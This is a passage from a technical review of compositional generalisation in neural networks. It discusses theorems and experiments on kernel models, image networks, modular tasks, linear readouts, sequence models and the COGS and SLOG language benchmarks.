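Suppose the numbers run from −4 to 4 and training contains only pairs that include 0, so p = 1. With β = 0.5, the model predicts about 5.3 for 4 + 4. With p = 4, it would predict about 7.1. More rows and columns reduce the leak but never remove it, and it makes no difference whether the new numbers lie between the training ones or beyond them. Depth eventually makes the leak worse. As the number of random layers grows, a network with ReLU activation comes to represent only whole combinations, and the model becomes a lookup table.

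The second failure, shortcut bias, appears in the task with a context. Each feature has six values, three indicating category 1 and three indicating category 2. In the hardest version, training omits every case in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1, which leaves 27 of the 36 feature pairs. The answer is category 1 for 18 of these pairs when the context makes the first feature decisive, and category 2 for 18 of them when it makes the second feature decisive. Predicting the answer from the context alone is therefore correct for two thirds of the training cases but wrong for every omitted case.

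Each kernel model got either all or none of the omitted cases right, depending on how strongly its features represented single components, pairs and full combinations. The models that failed gave large weights to the context and to full combinations, so they had learned the shortcut and memorised the exceptions. When training omitted only four feature pairs, the context predicted just 18 of 32 answers, and a much wider range of models succeeded. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity may explain why experiments disagree about the benefits of disentangled codes.

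### Tests on image networks

Ordinary networks change their features during training, so the theorem does not cover them. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore tested its predictions on three architectures. They replaced each component with a randomly chosen image from a category. A convolutional network received pairs of handwritten digits, while a residual network and a vision transformer received pairs of small photographs.

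On the addition task, the convolutional network's average prediction for new pairs was close to a fixed fraction of the correct sum, as the theory predicts. The results for the other two networks were similar but noisier. In all three, the fraction rose with the number of rows and columns in training. It also rose when the two images were further apart, which may be because the convolutional network's intermediate layers represented neighbouring digits more as a single combination than distant ones. Interpolation was no easier than extrapolation, except in one case with the largest training set. On the task with a context, all three networks did worse than chance on the hardest version and better than chance on the two easier ones.

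These predictions are good for such a simple theory, but they cover only the direction of effects, not their size. The tests also used only tasks that a conjunction-wise sum can solve. They therefore show that networks tend to learn such a sum when it solves the task, and make the same errors, but not that networks cannot learn anything else.

### More tasks and larger networks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that larger networks reduced the leak on a different kind of task, even though they can memorise more. They used the teachers from Schug and colleagues' earlier work on linked tasks, where each task mixes a few of M weight matrices, or modules, into one small network. The student this time was an ordinary network with no modules built in. It received a description of the task with each input, so it needed no examples of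 a new task.

Redhardt and colleagues held out between 12.5 and 99 per cent of the tasks. Networks did better on the held-out tasks as the number of training tasks grew, and the number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With enough training tasks, larger networks did consistently better. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than fully connected networks.

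The form of the description made little difference. The table shows results for 16 modules, with each task using up to three. The middle columns show how well a linear function could recover the mixing weights of held-out tasks, first from the description and then from the network's third hidden layer. All figures are R².

| Description of the task | Recovery from the description | Recovery from the hidden layer | Performance on held-out tasks |
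|---|---|---|---|
| The mixing weights themselves | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| An instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Weights scrambled by an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Weights with their ranges shuffled | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Examples of the task | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last three rows, a linear function could recover little or only part of the mixing weights from the original description, but it could recover nearly all of them from the code the network produced.

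Coverage mattered more than the form of the description. Performance fell when one module never occurred in training, when the modules formed two groups that never mixed, and when a few modules were very rare. A few very common modules did no harm. For the two separate groups, Redhardt and colleagues extend the earlier counterexample for hypernetworks to students of any kind and size, since two teachers can agree on every training task and disagree on the mixtures. (Their formal definition of linked tasks is slightly too loose, because it also links two tasks that merely both lack the same module.)

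They also prove that a network of moderate size can represent the correct solution. To come within ε of the teacher on every input, a ReLU network needs a number of neurons of the order

1/√ε + M

The construction first adds up the modules in the proportions that the task specifies, which takes a number of neurons proportional to M. It then multiplies the resulting weights by the inputs. A ReLU network cannot multiply exactly, but it can approximate a square by short straight lines, and a product is a difference of two squares:

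xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

With n straight pieces, the error in the square is at most 1/(4n²), so about 1/(2√ε) pieces are enough to keep the error below ε, which gives the term 1/√ε. Going from 16 to 32 modules raises the number of possible three-module combinations from 560 to 4,960 but only doubles the part of the network that depends on M.

This bound shows that a compact solution exists, but Redhardt and colleagues say it is an open question whether training finds it. They suspect that gradient descent tends to find it because it is simpler than memorising every task.

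The bound does not establish identifiability either. The formal definition requires that a network with the lowest possible loss on the training tasks also has the lowest possible loss on all tasks. Large networks don't meet this requirement if it must hold for every such network, because a large enough ReLU network can fit a finite set of training tasks exactly and give arbitrary answers on the rest. The experiments therefore show that, for these families of tasks and with linked coverage, training reached a good solution among many that fit.

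*COGITAO* (2025) tested whether the benefit of size carries over to visual reasoning. It trained two kinds of transformer with 1, 5 and 25 million parameters on 100,000 examples each, and found that the larger models were not noticeably better on unseen compositions. This limits how far the result from Redhardt and colleagues extends but does not contradict it, because they found that size helps only with enough different training tasks, and *COGITAO* kept the amount of data fixed.

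### More images or more combinations

"More data" can mean more examples of the same combinations or more combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* varies the two separately. In its datasets, two attributes, such as colour and digit, have n values each, and every value occurs with k values of the other attribute. The researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, to name both attributes, and even used the test combinations to choose when to stop training.

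With n = 3 and k = 1, accuracy on new combinations remained 60 to 80 per cent lower than on familiar ones even after a fourfold increase in the number of training images. In this design, each colour occurs with only one digit, so the labels do not determine whether the network should use the colour or the digit. Each pair remains its own unlinked group, however many images of the same three pairs are added. The experiment is therefore good evidence that quantity does not replace coverage, but poor evidence about what a network does when coverage is sufficient.

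The results for n = 3 and k = 2 are more informative, because the pairs are then linked. The network recognised nearly all digits in familiar combinations, but its accuracy fell by about 78 per cent in new ones, to below the one in three expected from guessing. A colour shortcut would explain this. Each colour occurs with two of the three digits in training and only with the third in the test, so a network that has learned which digits go with red will be wrong about every red digit in the test.

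Generalisation improved as the number of values or combinations grew. The researchers describe three phases, depending on the share of all combinations that occur in training. Below about 10 per cent, the features do not reliably distinguish the attributes. Between roughly 25 and 75 per cent, a linear classifier can read both attributes from the features perfectly, but the network's accuracy on new combinations is only 60 to 80 per cent. Above 75 per cent, the features become close to a sum of one vector per attribute value, and accuracy exceeds 90 per cent on most datasets.

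In the second phase, a linear classifier can read the attributes perfectly while the network still fails, but that classifier learned from all combinations, including those the network had never seen. Redhardt and colleagues trained their linear readout only on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, which is a harder test and a better indicator of whether the code can be recombined.

The two papers also seem to disagree about how much coverage is enough, but their percentages are hard to compare without the totals. One reports success with most tasks held out, while the network in the other needed three quarters of all combinations. A small share of a very large family can contain far more combinations than most of a small table. The problems also differ, since the students in Redhardt and colleagues' work received a description of the task, whereas the image network had to find the attributes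 in the pixels.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* also tested how close the features of two pretrained encoders come to being additive. It estimated a vector for each attribute value from two combinations that include it. CLIP, which learned from images and captions, did best on colours, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone, did best on shapes. Neither reached the perfect score that exactly additive features would allow.

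### Features that a simple readout can recombine

The same researchers later asked what features must look like if a simple readout is to generalise. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, keep the encoder fixed and train a linear readout for each concept. They impose three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination of concept values, some point in the feature space produces it.
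- Transferability: a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations is correct on all of them.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every image.

They prove that, for concepts with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss, the features must be a sum of one vector per concept, and different concepts must move the features in directions at right angles to each other. The result holds for two choices of permitted training sets. With k concepts, the first choice is all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half of the possible combinations and the smallest number that guarantees component coverage. The second is sets made up of a starting combination plus k others that each change one concept. With ten concepts, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and each training set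 contains 513 of them under the first choice and 11 under the second.

Even when each concept adds a fixed vector to the features, a trained linear readout can fail on a new combination. Suppose the first concept adds (1, 0) and the second adds (2, 1), starting from (0, 0), and training contains every combination except the first concept alone. To detect the first concept, the readout must separate (0, 0) and (2, 1), where it is absent, from (3, 1), where it is present. The line that separates them with the widest margin is vertical, at 2.5. The missing combination lies at (1, 0), so the readout wrongly marks the first concept as absent. A correct linear readout does exist, since the first coordinate minus twice the second is 1 whenever the concept is present and 0 otherwise. But both readouts fit the training data, and training tends towards the one with the widest margin. If the second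 concept instead added (0, 1), the widest-margin line would lie at 0.5 and the readout would classify the missing combination correctly.

Under the earlier proposition, two combinations per value are enough for a correct readout to exist. The later theorem also requires the right angles because it is about the readout that gradient descent finds.

The word "requires" in the title is justified only under the theorem's strong requirements. A network that generalises from its actual training set may still fail on another permitted set, or give slightly different probabilities after retraining, and the theorem then does not apply to it. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. In CLIP, DINO and the related model SigLIP, they found features that were partly additive, with concept directions nearly at right angles. Features closer to this ideal structure supported new combinations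 better, but the correlation does not show whether the structure causes the better generalisation or the reverse.

### Compositional codes that fail on new combinations

Compositional features do not guarantee good generalisation, even if the two tend to occur together. The compositional codes that *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* found, mentioned earlier, show why.

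The paper describes an input as a set of fillers, such as words, in roles, such as subject or object. Adding one vector per word would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same code. To keep them apart, the method multiplies every entry of a filler's vector f_i by every entry of its role's vector r_i, which is written f_i ⊗ r_i. It then adds up the results and applies a linear map W and a shift b:

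code = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

The researchers fitted this formula to the internal vectors of trained networks. They then replaced a network's own vector with the one from the formula and continued the computation. The outputs changed little, both in small networks that manipulated lists and in seven language models. The formula also allowed precise edits. When the researchers used it to move "clever" from the subject to the object of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

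The formula also worked for pairs of filler and role that were left out when it was fitted. When the researchers fitted it without any sentence that had "scientist" as its subject, it still gave the right code for such sentences. But the language model had almost certainly been trained on many sentences about what scientists do. The test therefore shows that the network treats familiar combinations consistently, but not how it would encode a combination it had not seen in training.

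Failure on a new combination can thus begin in the code itself, as in the two-ball encoder that was correct on every training image, or at a later stage. In the kernel models, the code was perfectly regular for every combination, seen or unseen, but the readout still attributed part of the output to whole combinations. Redhardt and colleagues observed something similar inside their networks. When they supplied the mixing weights directly, the input perfectly described any new task, but in networks with too little capacity, a linear function could no longer recover the weights from the deeper layers. These were the networks that failed on held-out tasks.

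Redhardt and colleagues found the same relation in four image generators asked to draw images such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt. The better a linear classifier could identify the requested parts from a model's late layers, the more often the picture was right. Classifier accuracy explained between 49 and 76 per cent of the variation in success across families of prompts, depending on the model. They also proved that a model which succeeds on most tasks must receive enough information to tell the tasks apart. That theorem concerns the task description, so only experiments support the link between linear codes in the hidden layers and success on new combinations.

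## Language, sequences and multi-step reasoning

In the hedgehog example from the COGS benchmark, a learner has seen "A hedgehog ate the cake" and must translate "The baby liked the hedgehog" into a logical formula, although "hedgehog" never occurs as an object in training. The guarantees for images do not cover this case. Words are discrete, so one cannot differentiate with respect to a noun. The composition function is unknown because the grammar is part of what the learner must find. Rules can apply to their own output, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat slept", so the number of components is not fixed. A word's contribution also depends on its context, since "hedgehog" names the eater in the first sentence and the one liked in the second.

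Even component coverage depends on how one defines the components. If the noun is one component and its role another, the training data cover both values. If each sentence position is a component, "hedgehog" may never appear in fifth position in the training data, and the test sentence then lies outside the recombination set.

### One function for every position

Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, prove guarantees for models that reuse the same function at every position. Their simplest case is the deep set, which ignores the order of its inputs:

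h(x₁, …, x_t) = ω(ψ(x₁) + … + ψ(x_t))

For example, if ψ is the logarithm and ω is the exponential function, h multiplies its inputs. The components are the positions in the sequence. The model must be correct on the whole recombination set. To generalise in length, it must also be correct on sequences of any length.

In the first theorem, ω multiplies the sum by a matrix A and then applies a known invertible function σ. The true function has the same form, with φ and B in place of ψ and A. Each input must take every value in a unit cube during training, but the training sequences may cover only some combinations of these values. Under these conditions, a model that fits sequences of up to T inputs is correct on all combinations at every length.

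The proof first undoes σ, which leaves two equal sums. Differentiating with respect to one input and integrating again gives

Aψ(x) = Bφ(x) + c

for some constant c. Adding this up over T inputs gives Tc = 0, so c is zero. In an additive function with a separate term for each component, constants could move from one term to another. Here there is only one term, so they cannot. This also removes the problem of the two separate squares, where training covered only pairs of low values and pairs of high values. Adding an offset a to the shared function for high values would change the sum for every high pair by 2a, and the training data would rule it out.

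Derivatives are unnecessary if training includes sequences of length one, as it does in the main version of the theorem. For a single input, σ(Aψ(x)) = σ(Bφ(x)), so Aψ(x) = Bφ(x). This step also works for words, and Ahuja and Mansouri extend several of their results to discrete inputs.

Their second theorem lets ω be any smooth invertible function, so the learner has to find the composition function as well. Let ρ be the true version of ω, and let a be the function that applies ρ and then undoes ω. Sequences of length one show that ψ(x) = a(φ(x)), and sequences of length two then show that

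a(α) + a(β) = a(α + β)

A continuous function with this property is linear, so the learned ω matches ρ up to a linear change of the sum. Comparing sequences of different lengths therefore identifies how the parts combine.

As stated, however, the second theorem's assumptions contradict each other. The inputs come from a closed cube, where a continuous φ is bounded, yet φ must take every possible value. Allowing unbounded inputs would resolve the contradiction. Some assumption like the one about φ's values is necessary, because longer sequences can have larger sums than any in training, and an unrestricted ω could take any values on those sums.

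Similar theorems cover three other architectures:

- a transformer with one attention layer and without the usual softmax normalisation;
- a state space model, which updates a hidden state linearly with each input;
- a recurrent network with a sigmoid activation.

For the transformer, every pair of input values must occur in training at every pair of positions, so only combinations of three or more inputs can be new. In the other two models, the hidden state must have the same size as the input and the output. Without such limits, the class would also contain a function that equals the true one up to length T and adds a constant beyond it. Li explains the guarantees by the three conditions discussed earlier: the architecture supplies the right structure, while varied data and limited capacity make the internal values carry exactly the information the task needs.

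In experiments, randomly chosen networks of the same architecture as the trained models generated the target outputs. Models trained on sequences of up to 10 inputs had very small errors on sequences of up to 100 and on held-out combinations. When the true function lay outside the model's class, the models did not generalise to longer sequences.

Another theorem applies to any finite class that contains the true function. Every wrong function in the class errs at some length, and there are finitely many of them, so some training length T₀ is enough to rule them all out. Since computers store weights with finite precision, the theorem applies to every real network that can represent the true function. But T₀ may be enormous, and the theorem gives no way to calculate it.

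### Swapping fragments that behave alike

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, assume much less about the functions. In their basic task, a model sees three symbols and predicts a fourth:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

Both f₁ and f₂ are random tables, and the model never sees the intermediate value b = f₁(x₁, x₂). It can learn about b only by noticing that two fragments (x₁, x₂) behave alike. Suppose the training data include these outputs for three fragments p, q and r:

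| Fragment | x₃ = 1 | x₃ = 2 | x₃ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| q | 7 | 4 | unseen |
| r | 7 | 5 | unseen |

Fragments p and q give the same output in both shared contexts, so they probably have the same intermediate value, and q with x₃ = 3 should give 9. Fragment r matches p in one context but differs in another, so the match was a coincidence. With 50 symbols, two different intermediate values give the same output in about one context out of 50.

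Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in training and produce the same output in all of them. The k-coverage of a training set contains every input that one can turn into a training input by swapping equivalent fragments, one after another. This resembles the graph for additive tables, but linking two rows there required only a shared column, not matching outputs.

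A swap can still be wrong if two different intermediate values agree in k contexts. For part of their analysis, Chang and colleagues therefore assume that k is larger than the number of contexts in which two different values can agree.

The amount of data required follows from a counting argument. With n symbols, there are n² fragments and about n intermediate values, so about n fragments share each value. Let q be the proportion of the n³ inputs that occur in training. Two fragments then share about nq² contexts on average, and when this number is small, the probability that they share at least k is of the order (nq²)^k. To connect all n fragments with the same intermediate value, each needs roughly one link or more, so n(nq²)^k must be at least about 1. Since the number of training examples is N = qn³, this gives

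N ≥ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

up to logarithmic factors. Chang and colleagues prove that this much data is enough, and that for k ≥ 2 there are tasks where less is not. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and approaches 2.5 as k grows.

They tested this with transformers trained from scratch. With 50 symbols and 5,000 examples, one shared context was enough to cover every test input whose two steps had each occurred in training, but the networks needed more than one. With 10,000 examples, they learned inputs with many shared contexts much earlier than inputs with few. Accuracy jumped to almost 100 per cent near 20,000 examples, which is about a third of the possible combinations of seen steps.

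The measured exponent was 2.26 and did not change between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. This is close to the predicted value for k = 2, but nobody measured k separately, and the theory allows any exponent from 2 to 2.5. At this exponent, doubling the number of symbols requires about 4.8 times as much data, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold.

When a test input needed a table entry that never occurred in training, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. The entries are random, so no learner could do better, and the result tells us little about the networks. Other tasks have regularities that let a learner generalise beyond coverage. Chang and colleagues give two examples, a function that ignores the order of its inputs and a task that uses the same function in both steps.

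Context-dependence is harder to overcome. In another task, x₂ affects the output through b and also enters the second step directly, so two fragments with the same b are interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂. Even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations, a network needed 36,000 passes through the data to reach 96 per cent accuracy. It also represented the same b differently for each value of x₂.

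Training the model to write intermediate values reduced the exponent for a three-step task from 2.58 to 1.76 and made tasks with two, three and five steps about equally demanding. It helped with the context-dependent task but did not solve it. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Models that answered directly scored 70 to 100 per cent on some splits and near zero on others, depending on whether training and test shared equivalent compositions. Models that answered step by step were more robust, but their scores still varied.

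### Hierarchies of smaller parts

A new combination of large parts may consist entirely of familiar combinations of small ones. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, give the example of a peacock eating rice. Someone who has seen a chicken eating rice and has also seen a peacock knows how a beak picks up grains and what a peacock's tail looks like, so both parts of the new scene are familiar.

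They model an image as the result of several levels of latent variables. A text description d fixes the top level, and each variable below depends on a few variables above it, its parents, through an arbitrary function plus noise. Their condition for a new description d to be composable is that, for every latent variable z, some training description d̃ satisfies

supp(Pa(z) | d) ⊆ supp(Pa(z) | d̃)

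where Pa(z) stands for the parents of z. In words, each function must already have received all the inputs that the new scene gives it. Different functions may rely on different training descriptions. This is close to Li's requirement that every step of a test example occurs in training, but it allows continuous variables.

The statement mentions only latent variables, but the pixels must meet the condition too. Otherwise, with a single level of latent variables, the condition would reduce to component coverage, which does not determine the images an arbitrary generator produces. Kong and colleagues also describe the condition as necessary in one passage, although they prove only that it is sufficient. If two training descriptions each cover half of the inputs a function needs, the data determine the function even though neither description is enough alone.

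The theorem is more useful for sparse hierarchies, because a variable with few parents has fewer combinations of parent values to cover in training. It does not help when the interaction itself is new, for example when two shapes overlap at test time but never did in training.

A second theorem gives conditions under which text and images determine the latent variables, up to their order within a level and an invertible transformation of each variable. The main conditions are that the variables in a level are independent given the level above, and that the level above affects them in sufficiently different ways. For three variables, the second condition requires at least seven settings of the level above. That condition uses derivatives of probability densities, so it does not suit latent variables that are words.

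Kong and colleagues then adapted an image generator to add finer details at later steps and to keep concepts apart. It scored 79.3 on a benchmark of detailed prompts, compared with 74.9 for the best earlier model in the main comparison. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the benchmark does not control which combinations occurred in training and because removing the sparsity penalty slightly raised the scores for objects and relations.

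*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* uses a similar hierarchy with discrete variables. The modules are skills, such as adding two numbers, and routing mechanisms, which determine which earlier result a step uses. The training data are problems with written solutions, called traces.

Ranks of probability tables take the place of derivatives. Suppose two parts of a trace are related only through one hidden choice with two options. Their joint probability table is then a sum of two tables, one per option, in which the two parts are independent. The non-negative rank is the smallest number of such tables that add up to the joint table, so here it is at most 2, however large the joint table is. An unusually low rank can reveal both a hidden choice and its number of options.

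The identification theorem states that the distribution of traces determines the hidden choices and their connections, up to renaming the options. It requires, among other things, that each choice has an observable cue related to no other choice, that different options have different visible consequences, and that no two choices have identical connections. A second theorem, for new problems, requires every local combination of modules to have occurred in training.

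Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also play different roles in the theory. If the fine-tuning data contain one standard solution per problem, the same modules always appear together, and the data may not be enough to tell them apart. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out its own solutions. Suppose one attempt in ten contains a certain step, and attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time with it and 20 per cent without it. By Bayes' rule, the step occurs in 25 per cent of successful attempts, so rewarding success makes it more common. Rewarding success does the same for a shortcut that happens to earn rewards, and it cannot help with a step the model never tries.

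The experiments used 24 functions that transform strings. A model fine-tuned on compositions of three functions then received one of two kinds of reinforcement learning.

| Training | Accuracy on unseen compositions of four functions |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on compositions of three | 42.6% |

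Training on compositions helped far more than training on their parts, as one would expect if training has to include examples of modules working together. When the researchers left eight functions out of reinforcement learning, adding them back in isolation also did little to improve performance on deeper compositions. Models did best on unseen compositions when the two training stages had no compositions in common. That arrangement may also have increased the total number of compositions in training, so the benefit need not come from reinforcement learning itself. The experiments also do not establish that the networks contain the modules that the theorem identifies.

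### The hedgehog as an object

In simplified form, the correct translation of "The baby liked the hedgehog" is

like (agent: baby, theme: hedgehog)

Here the agent is the one who likes and the theme is the one who is liked. A function that labels every hedgehog as an agent would fit all the training sentences, as would one that translates the word as "porcupine" whenever it is an object. The correct answer follows only if the learner treats certain things as the same:

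- "Hedgehog" contributes the same symbol as an object as it does as a subject.
- The role comes from the noun's place in the sentence, so a hedgehog after "liked" is a theme, just as a cake would be.
- The pattern of subject, verb and object works the same way for every noun that can fill it.

The learner must also know "baby" and "liked" from other sentences. Chang and colleagues' definition does not treat such words as interchangeable, because it allows two fragments to be swapped only if the outputs are identical, and "A hedgehog ate the cake" never has the same translation as "A dog ate the cake". The definition would have to be weakened so that the outputs need only match after exchanging the symbols for the two animals. In a hierarchical model, whether training covers the new case depends on how the modules are divided. If one module translates the noun and another assigns the role,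 both have received their inputs before, but a single module that does both has never received "hedgehog" together with the role of theme.

Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, ask which identifications each of the 21 kinds of held-out case in the COGS benchmark requires. They give each word an address, the path of grammatical labels that leads to it. In "Emma ate the cake on the table", for example, "cake" has the address "theme" and "table" the address "theme, on". Let R(a) be the set of words that occur at address a in training. If a rule σ merges some addresses, the words allowed at a become

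the union of R(a′) over all a′ with σ(a′) = σ(a)

This is a simple case of a left Kan extension, a construction from category theory that extends a mapping to new objects. A test sentence is covered if its set of merged addresses occurs in training and each word is allowed at its address. "Hedgehog" is not in R(theme), but merging agent, theme and recipient into a single argument role allows it as a theme. This merge raises coverage of common nouns that move from subject to object from 0 to 99.8 per cent.

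Each column in the table below keeps the previous column's identifications and adds more. Under "last label", addresses count as the same if they end in the same label. Under "word classes", a word can appear wherever another word of its class does. Figures are percentages of covered sentences.

| Held-out case | None | Last label | Argument roles | Word classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb in another construction | 88–90 | 89–91 | 89–91 | 100 |
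| More deeply nested clauses | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Noun in another role | 0 | 0 | 99.8–100 | 100 |
| Modified noun as subject | 2.5 | 60.4 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| Word seen only by itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| More deeply nested modifiers | 0 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.2 |

According to the paper, the method counts how often each label occurs, but then no sentence with clauses nested more deeply than any in training could match. The calculation behind the nested-clause result apparently checked only which labels occur, and so set no limit on repetition. This would also explain the low figure for modifiers. Long chains usually contain "in", "on" and "beside", while the short chains in training have room for at most two of them. Treating the three prepositions as one, along with other broad mergers, raised coverage to 98.5 per cent but left only two distinct sentence patterns in the training set.

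Maeda and colleagues chose the identifications by hand and trained no model, so their analysis shows what would follow from assuming them, not whether a learner would adopt them. Kim and Linzen's transformer scored 0 on nested clauses, although a single identification covers almost all of them. Coverage also concerns only where words may appear, not what the sentence means. An identification can also be too broad. English pronouns have different forms for subject and object, so merging the two roles for every word would permit "The baby liked he".

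### What a transformer can compute and what it can learn

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* argues that no pure transformer can learn to handle sentences of unlimited depth. Handling unlimited depth is the standard described earlier, applied here to a finite set of operations on a finite set of values.

The argument uses a fragment of English with the words "true" and "false" and three constructions, "both … and …", "either … or …" and "it is not the case that …". Deciding whether such a sentence is true means evaluating a logical formula. This is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, the problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A transformer that answers in one pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits it to the class TC⁰, where circuits have a fixed depth but their gates can count. The argument makes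 the standard assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

A transformer with suitable weights can compute anything a computer can if it writes out intermediate steps. But the paper cites a result by Kraus and colleagues (2026) that what such a transformer can learn and extend to longer inputs still lies within TC⁰. The result holds for a finite set of symbols and standard position encodings.

For these English sentences, ten short examples are enough to determine the truth of every longer sentence, because "and" and "or" each have four combinations of inputs and "not" has two. The learner only needs to know how the sentences break into parts and to assume that each construction works the same way at every depth.

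| Question about the English fragment | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do the data determine the function? | yes, given that assumption |
| Can a transformer compute it in one pass? | no, if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ |
| Can it do so with written steps? | yes, with suitable weights |
| Can it learn to do so at every length? | no, under the conditions of Kraus and colleagues |

The argument has little bearing on existing benchmarks, however. In COGS, models train on nesting depths of up to 2 and are tested on depths from 3 to 12, and the paper notes that a function in TC⁰ can pass any finite test. The theorem therefore cannot explain why transformers fail at depth 3. COGS also requires a formula as output, not a truth value. In the English fragment, translating between sentences and formulas is word-by-word replacement, and the hard part is evaluating the result. Formulas can also grow without limit,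 so they do not fit a definition that allows only finitely many values. The paper does not establish which benchmark categories are hard in this sense.

The requirement that the set of symbols be finite is another weak point. Kraus and colleagues also show that transformers can overcome the barrier if they have an unlimited supply of marker symbols for their intermediate steps. The paper rejects this solution because language has finite means, but its definition limits the language's operations and values, not the symbols a learner uses in its intermediate steps.

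On SLOG, a harder successor to COGS, transformers scored 40.6 per cent, while AM-Parser, which has built-in rules for combining meanings, scored 70.8 per cent. AM-Parser only has to learn which rule applies where, so the two scores measure different tasks, as the paper points out. AM-Parser is in much the same position as the sprite model that was given its composition function in advance. Its lead shows the value of knowing that function. Because SLOG is also a finite test, the lead is not evidence of a limit on what transformers can compute.
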